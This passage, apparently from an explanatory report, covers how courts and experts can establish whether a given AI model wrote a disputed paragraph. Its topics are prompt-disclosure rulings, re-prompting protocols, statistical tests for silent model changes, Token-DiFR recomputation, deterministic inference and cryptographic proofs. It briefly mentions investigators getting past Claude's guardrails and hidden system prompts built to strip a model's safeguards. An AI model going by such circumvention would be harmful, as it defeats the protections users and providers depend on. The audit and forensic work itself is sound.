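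Selection can also happen within a transcript. According to OpenAI's brief, the Times asked ChatGPT for the opening paragraphs of an article and then repeatedly for "the next sentence". ChatGPT returned text from the first, second, 26th, 27th, eighth and ninth paragraphs, in that order. OpenAI accuses the Times of rearranging ChatGPT's answers and using ellipses to make separate snippets look continuous. Publishing complete transcripts would settle such a dispute.

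American courts don't always require this much disclosure. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* attached prompts and ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint to support the claim that OpenAI had trained on the books. LexBlog's *Authors Fight Court Order to Produce Pre-Suit Testing Data from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the examples "preferred, cherry-picked results". In June 2024 the magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand over all their test prompts and outputs, including those that did not support their claims.

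The district judge reversed the order that August, in a ruling that eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes at length. The authors' lawyers had written the prompts, which therefore revealed the lawyers' thinking about "how to interrogate ChatGPT". Courts almost never order a party to disclose its lawyers' opinions, and OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for these. The ruling protected the tests that the complaint had not disclosed.

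Other courts have followed *Tremblay*, but a party can lose the protection by relying on its own tests at trial. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California at first refused to make music publishers disclose prompts they had not relied on. The publishers then planned to show that their investigators had obtained song lyrics from Claude despite its guardrails. *Split decision* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen responded by ordering them to produce all the prompts and outputs, negative as well as positive, from the investigation they conducted after filing suit. She reasoned that Anthropic had to be able to cross-examine a witness who described getting past the guardrails, as quoted in *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

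Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that Disney did not have to disclose prompts that had failed to produce the material in its complaint against the image generator Midjourney. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

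These rulings decide what one side can force the other to reveal, so they are a poor guide to what makes a test believable. If Lind's lawyers ran the tests and passed only the successes to the expert, the expert might honestly report a 100% success rate. The expert should run every test personally and disclose every prompt, setting and failed run, whether or not a court would demand it. The failed runs are needed to calculate the success rate, and the likelihood ratio depends on that rate.

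### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

Asking Corvid whether it wrote a paragraph normally can't establish whether it did. Generating a reply does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation contains no record of its replies to other users. It answers by predicting a plausible reply, not by recalling what it wrote. Some services let a model search the user's own past chats. In that case the old chat is the evidence, and an investigator should ask to see it.

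In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades because of its answers. The university later said that no student had failed the class as a result. The instructor could have checked the method by asking the same question about student essays written before ChatGPT existed.

Asking a model to judge a text's style is different because the prompt contains the evidence. Granta did this in May 2026 after readers suspected that Jamir Nazir had used AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta published the winners on its website but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown Claude the story and asked whether it was AI-generated.

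Claude's long answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also included a few passages, one of them about a morning greeting, as examples of the kind of odd detail that models rarely produce unprompted. Rausing called AI the most efficient tool for revealing AI text, apart from human hunches, but acknowledged that the criticism of the prize's writers might reflect AI bias.

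The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated without AI tools because of concerns about artistic ownership and consent. It interviewed the regional winners about their creative process and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that no winner had used AI to write a story. Nazir later won the overall prize.

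If the foundation is right, "almost certainly" was a confident mistake. Desai and colleagues nevertheless argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early", because later models are as accurate as specialised detectors. That is a fair defence of asking a model, but it is too generous to the way Granta did it, because a better model would not have supplied the details missing from Rausing's statement. The statement reports one answer and mentions no model version, comparison stories or error rate for Caribbean fiction.

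Drafts and time stamps bear directly on how Nazir wrote this story. They too are imperfect evidence, since a determined cheat can fake them and the foundation had its own reputation to protect.

### A fair protocol

Lind's expert should write the whole plan down before sending the first prompt, and ideally let Halden comment on it. A reasonable version would look like this:

1. Someone who has heard Reeve's account but has not seen the paragraph writes 20 questions that Reeve might have asked. Questions that already mention theft go into a separate group, and the expert reports their results separately.
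2. The expert chooses the oldest suitable version of Corvid still available and four rivals, including any known imitator. Search and memory stay off in the main test. The expert records each model identifier, system prompt and setting.
3. Every model answers every question 50 times, each time in a new conversation.
4. The expert defines in advance what counts as an accusation, a near match and a shared mistake. An assistant then removes the models' names and shuffles the replies, and two people score them independently.
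5. The expert publishes all the replies and scores, including refusals and technical failures.

This gives 1,000 replies per model. If Corvid never accuses Lind, its average rate of doing so across the 20 questions is probably below 0.3%. The bound for any single question is looser, about 6%, because each has only 50 runs. An expert who thinks one question is by far the most likely should plan more runs for it.

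The number of runs has to stay fixed because stopping early can exaggerate the result. Suppose Corvid accuses Lind in 5% of runs on average, and the expert stops at the first accusation. That accusation has a 23% chance of coming within five runs, in which case the expert would report a rate of 20% or more.

The plan also needs controls. The expert should ask the same questions about invented charity treasurers, because if the model's answers accuse any unfamiliar treasurer of theft, the accusation is not specific to Lind. The expert should also test the method on several hundred paragraphs of known origin, with the original prompts hidden from the testers. This would measure how often the method identifies the wrong model when the testers have to guess the prompt, which is the error rate a court would need.

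## Showing which version was running

Re-prompting shows how a model behaves now, but Lind needs to know how Corvid behaved on 12 March. Statistical tests can show whether a service changed between two dates, and some cost only a few dollars a year to run. But outsiders can run them on a private model like Corvid only if somebody saved its outputs before the dispute, and even then the tests cannot show which version answered Reeve.

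### How a service changes under the same name

The most drastic change is a switch to different weights. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting a change from outside, which the company's changelog explained. A customer who had logged only the requested name would have a record of the wrong model.

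Hosts can also compress or fine-tune a model without telling anyone. For *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. The replies from 11 of them differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. On one task, the replies from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

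The system prompt can change while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Grok on X received a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Rogue employees reportedly caused two of them, and a bad update caused the third.

Faults in the serving system can alter replies too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. InfoQ (2025) describes two more bugs from the same period. One corrupted some output from three Claude models, and the other interfered with the choice of likely tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic finished rolling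 out the fixes on 18 September. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems.

Routing can also be deliberate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Finally, an app can change while the API behind it, the interface that outside developers use, does not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, none of which affected the API. This matters to Lind because Reeve used a chat app, and an expert who tested only Halden's API could miss a new system prompt in the app.

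### Comparing replies from two dates

Model equality testing, the method Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints, needs only the text of the replies. Its null hypothesis is that two sets of replies come from the same distribution. In Lind's case, one set would be replies somebody saved in March, and the other would be Corvid's replies to the same prompts today.

The test estimates a distance between the two sets:

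D = E[k(m, m′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(m, t)].

Here m and m′ are two March replies to the same prompt, t and t′ are two of today's replies to it, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. E is the average. Suppose two March replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two of today's agree at 13, and a March reply agrees with one of today's at 9. The distance is then 12 + 13 − 2 × 9 = 7. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 7 is large, the expert shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least that far apart.

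Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 replies to each, and set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of compressed and watermarked copies. A positive result is therefore about 15 times as likely if such a change has happened as if it has not (0.774/0.05). A negative result only divides the odds of a change by about 4, so it is fairly weak evidence that the March version is still running.

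A negative result also applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and cautioned that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the real model.

A positive result can have a trivial cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face and found a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. Once the researchers restored the space, the method reported a difference in only 21% of trials. Lind's expert should check that whoever saved the March replies did not edit them, even slightly.

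### Comparing a service with a local copy

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that requires the weights of the claimed version but no saved replies. Its null hypothesis is that the service and a local copy of the model produce the same distribution of replies.

For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. The tester then uses the local copy to find where each token in a reply ranks among the likely next tokens, and scores the reply by averaging the logarithms of those ranks. If the two models are the same, the score of the service's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. The tester records its position as r, the fraction of local replies that score lower, with ties broken at random.

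Over n prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest value. If the service's replies are consistently more surprising to the local copy than its own replies are, the values bunch near 1 and the statistic grows.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest provider that swaps in another model for only some requests. They averaged the detection rate over every proportion of swapped requests, from none to all. For copies compressed to 4 bits per weight, this average was 39% to 64%, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies it was only 5% to 13%, so the test would usually miss mild compression. The test detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards much more often, averaging 86% to 90%.

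The false-alarm rate was meant to be 5%. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor, the test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials. A court should know that different hardware can raise the false-alarm rate slightly.

Halden keeps Corvid's weights private, so Lind could use this test only if Halden cooperated or a court ordered access. If Halden had kept every retired version, an expert could compare the saved replies from March with each one. This would come closer than any outside test to identifying which version was running.

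### Tracking token probabilities

Some services report the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with each reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that these reveal small changes very cheaply. Their method sends the single letter "x" ten times, asks for one token in return, and records the logarithms of the reported probabilities. It does the same at a later date and calculates

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

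where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two dates and n is the number of different tokens seen. The null hypothesis is that the log-probabilities have the same distribution on both dates. Averaging is necessary because the reported numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The AUROC, the chance of scoring an altered model above an unaltered one, was 0.92 for this method and 0.67 for model equality testing. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

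This sensitivity both helps and hinders Lind. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would probably have almost no effect on how often Corvid accuses people of theft. It also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. On one endpoint, the reported tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. An alarm is a reason to check for changes in behaviour relevant to the case, such as the rate of accusations.

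Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

### Choosing inputs that are almost tied

The 2026 method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works without token probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie.

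Suppose two tokens have the same logit and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds between them become e^0.05, or about 1.05 to 1, a difference that would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the model picks the raised token almost every time.

Limited numerical precision and small variations between runs create many exact ties, which should otherwise be very rare. To find some, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. On most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input. The tester then collects 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs, and every later check needs only three answers to each. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters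 have not changed.

Three answers to one input are not enough to show that a model has changed. If an unchanged model picks each of two tied tokens half the time, it gives the same answer three times in a row in a quarter of checks. If the inputs are independent, the chance of this happening on all five is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers therefore average the shift over the inputs before deciding.

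The table summarises the four tests. The requests are those needed for each new check once any baseline exists.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Saved replies or the weights | 250 | 77% (median for compressed and watermarked copies) | Set at 5% |
| Rank-based test | The weights | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit copies | Set at 5%, 6–9% on other hardware |
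| Log-probability tracking | Saved token probabilities | 10 | AUROC of 0.92 | Depends on the alarm threshold |
| Border inputs | Saved answers to border inputs | 15 | AUROC of 0.90 | Depends on the alarm threshold |

The two cheapest tests may not work on models like GPT-6 Astra, which has limits on token probabilities and temperature. Border inputs also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model produced.

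### What a detected change can show

Unannounced changes are common enough to matter. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a service has about a 44% chance of at least one change in eight months. But the rate varies a lot between providers. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open models. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints changed within 23 days, nearly three times the earlier rate.

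Nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were real. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the 2025 study required the score to rise at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

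Suppose an independent monitor has Corvid's replies from 1 March and 20 March. If a sensitive test finds no difference, the same version was probably running on 12 March, unless Halden made a change and reversed it in between. If today's replies differ from both, the expert knows that prompting Corvid again would test a different system from Reeve's. The expert can't use this comparison to name either version or as evidence that Corvid wrote the paragraph.

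Testing also can't show what happened to a single request. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a test with 250 requests would have encountered it only about twice, too few times to change the result. Judging only by when it was sent, a Sonnet 4 request in the worst hour had an 84% chance of reaching the right servers. That meets the balance of probabilities standard, but a criminal court would need the record of the request itself.

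### Version names, changelogs and archives

A version name in a saved API response is useful evidence because software recorded it at the time, though an alias is weaker evidence than a fixed identifier. Together AI's redirect shows that even a name with a version number can lead to another model, so the expert should also look for redirects in force on the date of the response.

A provider's changelog is good evidence of the changes it lists but much weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because providers don't announce everything. Of the eight changes in the 2026 study, public changelogs directly confirmed one and offered a possible explanation for two more. Halden could also have edited its changelog after Lind complained, so a copy someone else saved before the complaint would be more convincing.

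If Halden still offers a version pinned to its March weights, that is the best one to test, as with re-prompting. The chat app may never have used that version, though.

Third-party archives help only if they contain data from the right model. Gao and colleagues published a million replies from five open models, including samples from commercial services. These replies could serve as a baseline for those models but not for Corvid. A record of Corvid's log-probabilities after the letter "x" could show when the model changed, but not whether the old version tended to accuse people of theft. For any archive, the expert needs to know who collected it, through which service, with what settings, and how to confirm the dates.

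An archive started after the dispute can preserve the evidence that remains, though it can't show how Corvid behaved in March. Lind's lawyers should have saved several hundred of Corvid's replies on the day they heard about the screenshot. In 2024, even the most expensive of Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar.

### Separate proof for each version

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English High Court case about Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, the version mattered and the records were poor. Getty, which licenses photographs, complained that the model produced pictures with imitations of the visible watermarks of Getty and its iStock business. For the trade mark claim, both sides agreed that Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version had produced at least one such picture in the United Kingdom. Proof for one version was not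 enough for the others, because the versions had different training data and filters.

Many of Getty's examples came with no record of the version, so the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, considered what she could infer from the dates. She inferred that four images from 27 August 2022 came from one of versions 1.1 to 1.4, but could not tell which. She drew a similar inference about images from 1 October 2022, since the evidence suggested that version 1.5 came out later. But she refused to draw one about an image from 28 August, because the user who sent it to Getty had mentioned Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, and any of the three might have made it.

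Dates also counted against Getty. It attributed one image to SD XL, a later version, but the image dated from 4 March 2023, more than a month before Stability released the first public version of SD XL. The judge found that a version still in development had produced the image, so the image was not evidence about the weights Stability later released.

New experiments did not supply the missing evidence. Getty's side prompted SD XL and version 1.6 2,600 times with prompts designed to produce watermarks, and reported no watermarks. Separate experiments produced one from SD XL and three from version 1.6, but the judge considered the prompts unrepresentative of ordinary use. Getty then asked her to infer that the later versions had the same fault as the earlier ones. She declined because Stability's internal messages described work to remove watermarked images from the training data, and because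 she had seen no examples from ordinary users after the release.

The trade mark claim therefore went forward for both Getty and iStock watermarks from the version 1 models that Stability itself had made available, but only for Getty watermarks from version 2. It failed for SD XL and version 1.6. The court gave considerable weight to Stability's admissions about the earlier versions. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal Getty took to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 concerns copyright.

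Lind has to prove the origin of one specific paragraph, which is harder than what Getty had to prove. Getty had to show only that some user in the country had received such an image, so the judge could rely on general evidence, including posts on Reddit. Under the same reasoning, a similar accusation that another user received in March would help Lind more than one that Corvid generates in November, especially if that user could testify. Getty hid the names of the people who had reported watermarks and called none of them as witnesses, which the judge said limited the value of their messages.

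## Recomputing an output from its prompt, weights and seed

Lind's case would be much easier if Halden found a backup containing Reeve's full prompt, the reply, the identifier of Corvid's weights, the settings and the seed. An expert could then recompute the reply by running the same weights over the recorded prompt and output. With a complete record, recomputation can tie a text to one set of inputs, which no test of style can do, but it can't show that the record is genuine.

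### Why an identical request can give different text

Running the request again and comparing the two texts often fails as a test, even at a temperature of 0, when the software always picks the most probable token and the seed has no effect.

A recomputed output can differ from the original because computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

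A model does many additions for each token, and their order depends partly on how busy the server is, because the software may split up the sums differently when a batch contains more requests. A different order can slightly change the rounding errors, which can change the chosen token when two have nearly equal scores.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City".

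One changed token usually changes the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests individually and then in changing batches. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. So if Halden reran Reeve's prompt and got a different paragraph, that would be weak evidence against the log.

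Thinking Machines removed the variation with batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for serving models.

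These methods need the same hardware for every run. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) compared runs by their hashes, short codes that change if any part of the data changes. All 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 processors matched, but no run on an H100 matched one on the older A100. The hashes covered the logits as well as the tokens. The logits differed by only about one ten-millionth, so many of the texts may still have been identical.

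### Token-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test called Token-DiFR for cases where small numerical differences are unavoidable. It works like this:

1. The expert feeds the recorded prompt and reply into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in the reply.
2. The expert uses the seed to recreate the random number that the original software drew for each token in the vocabulary.
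3. At each position, the expert repeats the Gumbel-Max step described earlier. The token with the highest total is the one the copy would choose.
4. The score for the position is the gap between that highest total and the total for the recorded token. It is zero if they are the same token.
5. The expert caps very large gaps, so that a few outliers cannot dominate, and averages the scores.
6. The expert compares the average with those from honest runs of the same model.

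In the first step, the copy of the model always continues from the recorded words, even where it would have generated another token. This keeps one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text this way is also often three to five times faster than generating it.

If c is the recorded token, the score at one position is

δ = min[ maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c), Δ ],

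where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number, T is the temperature and Δ is the cap.

The next example continues the one with seeds A and B, in which Corvid had written "In 2019 Lind". The next words in the recorded reply are "took money from", and the logged seed is A. The figures for the last two tokens are again made up.

| Recorded token | Its total | Copy's choice | Highest total | Gap |
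|---|---|---|---|---|
| took | 2.10 | took | 2.10 | 0 |
| money | 3.42 | funds | 3.45 | 0.03 |
| from | 4.80 | from | 4.80 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.01. At the second position, "funds" and "money" were almost tied, so rounding could easily have reversed them. If the log listed seed B, "stole" would have a total of 2.5 at the first position and "took" would have 1.3, a gap of 1.2. Even if the other two tokens matched, the average would be 0.4.

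In tests on three open models, using the wrong seed produced average gaps of 0.27 to 0.51. Honest runs averaged at most 0.02 when the serving software was the same, and at most 0.06 when it was different.

Texts generated with the recorded prompt, weights and seed matched the recomputed copy on over 98% of tokens in most set-ups, and on 95% in the noisiest. Texts generated with the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85%, because many tokens are so predictable that the seed makes no difference. An 85% match reported in court would therefore mean that the text had failed the test. For the 400 tokens of the Lind paragraph, a genuine record should give at least 380 matches and usually more than 392, while the wrong seed would give about 304 to 340.

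### What an AUC of 0.999 means

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a provider secretly using a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. They report an AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens, and 0.9993 on the hardest of the three models. AUC (also called AUROC) is here the chance that a batch of tokens from the compressed model scores worse than one from an honest run, so at 0.9993 the test would rank about 7 such pairs in 10,000 in the wrong order.

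That figure covers every possible alarm threshold, including some that raise too many false alarms for a court. With false alarms held below 1%, the score for 300 tokens fell to 0.977, which corresponds to catching about 95% of compressed batches on average. With 100 tokens, the test would catch fewer than 60%. A wrong seed was much easier to detect, and 100 tokens were enough to catch more than 99% of cases.

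The result may not fully apply to a single paragraph. The researchers drew each batch of tokens at random from replies to 2,000 prompts, so each batch mixed predictable and unpredictable passages. Three hundred consecutive tokens of very predictable prose would provide less evidence.

An average can also hide a small edit. Suppose Reeve changed one word of a genuine 400-token reply, and the new word has a gap of 6. This raises the average gap by only 0.015, which rounding could explain. But in honest runs of one Llama model, only about 1 token in 100,000 had a gap above 4.5. The expert should therefore examine the largest gaps individually.

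Top-k or top-p filtering can remove the recorded token from the copy's list. This happened to about 1 in 2,000 honest tokens for the same Llama model. At that rate, roughly one in six honest 400-token replies would contain such a token, so finding a single one does not prove tampering.

### With and without the seed

Without the seed, the expert can still calculate cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the recorded tokens, where p is the probability the copy gives to each. A low value means the copy gives the tokens high probability on average. According to Karvonen and colleagues, detecting problems such as compression this way takes about 5 to 10 times as much text as it does with the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat the test by adjusting the substitute model's temperature until the average matches the expected value.

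For the Llama model, the average cross-entropy was practically the same whether the seed was right or wrong. Besides being less accurate, the measure therefore can't help Lind distinguish the reply in the screenshot from thousands of others that Corvid might have given to the same question.

| What the expert has | Method | What a good match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, weights and seed | Token-DiFR | These inputs lead to this text, almost token for token | Whether the inputs are genuine, and when the run took place |
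| Prompt and weights | Cross-entropy | This version could plausibly have given this reply | Whether it did, and whether other versions fit equally well |
| Text only | Style classifier | The text resembles one family's writing | The version, the prompt, and any imitator |

### Consistent with a model or generated by it

A provider can make checking easier by saving a small fingerprint of some of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to the logits. In Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P, which turns thousands of numbers into a handful, and stores the result f = Pa. The verifier later runs a trusted copy of the model over the same text, calculates its own fingerprint f̂ with the same matrix, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖.

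Comparing activations is a very sensitive test, because a compressed model's activations differ even where it picks the same token. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. The verifier does not need the sampling seed.

But the activations depend on the text that goes through the model, not on how anyone chose its words. Like the older checks described at the start, Activation-DiFR would therefore pass a paragraph that someone typed and then ran through Corvid. A match shows only that the text and the activations are consistent with the model. In tests on the hardest model, Activation-DiFR was practically no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed when false alarms were held below 1%.

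Token-DiFR comes much closer to proving generation because the words must also agree with the random numbers. If the prompt and seed are fixed in advance, a forger can't choose the words. A forger who could choose the seed could search for one that produces the desired paragraph, but the search would be hopeless for ordinary prose because any exact sequence of 400 tokens is so unlikely.

### Services that always give the same answer

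If a service always gives the same reply to the same request, the expert can check whether the texts are identical. EigenAI is built this way. Each request specifies the software package, type of processor, driver, sampling rule and seed. The company running the model signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and reply, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the result during a set period. A group of verifiers then reruns the request inside protected hardware and compares the output byte for byte.

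Alves and colleagues report that their routines for multiplying matrices keep 95% to 98% of the normal speed. A whole service can slow down much more. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in their main tests. The mode can also slow down every request in a batch when only one needs it. With 11 requests running together, turning it on for one cut the total from 931 tokens per second to 415.

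Their own system, LLM-42, generates text in the usual fast way and then checks it. Every few dozen tokens, it replays the latest ones in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the replay, and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need an exact answer. In the same test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

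An auditor can save time by replaying only part of a reply. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) reports that generating a 792-token reply took 32 seconds, while regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds. Random partial checks are a good way to catch a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model. For the Lind paragraph, where one altered word could matter, the expert should check every token.

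This would help Lind only if Halden had adopted such a system before March. Halden would also have to keep the same type of processor and the same software available until the trial.

### Cryptographic proofs

The methods so far require the person checking to have the model's weights, or to trust someone who does. A cryptographic proof can remove that requirement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype for such proofs. A provider first commits to a model, which fixes the weights, and can then prove that a response came from it without revealing the weights.

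Proof systems differ in what they cover. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing design, reports that a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the most probable continuation of a given passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion. Neither setting checks random sampling, so FlashProve can't yet prove that a particular seed led to the paragraph about Lind. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the same text.

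Sable proves a whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the reply stops. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That would be trivial in a lawsuit but a large expense for a provider that had to prove every reply. Proof systems are improving quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model.

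Sable has two drawbacks for a case like Lind's. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would leak private weights. Sable also works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, that version's most probable token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version would therefore almost never reproduce 400 tokens that the ordinary Corvid had written, so Halden would have had to serve Reeve the whole-number version.

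Song's system is meant to avoid this problem by checking the model that the provider actually runs, within a tolerance for rounding. To save work, it checks only random parts of the computation. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The system is a sensible way to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but it couldn't settle whether Corvid or somebody else chose the word "stole".

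Proving which model version is running may be more realistic for now than proving every word of a reply. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving the version appears technically feasible with current methods.

### Recomputing the Lind paragraph

Only Halden has the weights needed for these recomputations, and it is a party to the dispute. It would be better for a court-appointed expert to run them on Halden's premises, using the retired weights and the original sampling code. If Halden used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, the expert would also need a record of how the system chose each token.

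The seed is the item most likely to be missing, because providers rarely keep seeds for chat replies. A seed would be unnecessary if Corvid had run at a temperature of 0, but chat services usually sample at a higher temperature.

A failed match could also come from an incomplete record. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running the same Llama model, two scored poorly at least partly because they used an older prompt format and system prompt. If Halden's log left out a search result or a saved memory about Reeve, a genuine paragraph could also fail to match. The expert should therefore recompute several hundred other replies that Halden logged on 12 March. If those match and the Lind paragraph does not, something is wrong with that paragraph's record. If none of them match, the expert has probably set up the model incorrectly.

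Whoever controls all the inputs can also fabricate a successful match later. Suppose Halden wanted to blame Reeve. It could write a prompt that contains the accusation and asks Corvid to repeat it, run the model in November and date the entry 12 March. Token-DiFR would find an almost perfect match. The expert could detect this by recomputing the scores with 100 other seeds. If the recorded tokens score highest every time, the prompt determined the words and the seed adds no evidence. But this test would not show whether Reeve or Halden wrote the prompt.

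A more patient forger could start with an innocent question, run Corvid with different seeds until a reply accused Lind, and save that seed. The model would really have generated the text, and testing other seeds would reveal nothing unusual, but the date would be false. Cryptographic proofs don't establish the date either. Song says a proof shows that the provider holds a valid computation, which it could have carried out after the reply. The expert therefore needs separate evidence that the prompt, reply and seed already existed on 12 March, such as a signed receipt that Reeve received that day.

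## Watermarks in generated text

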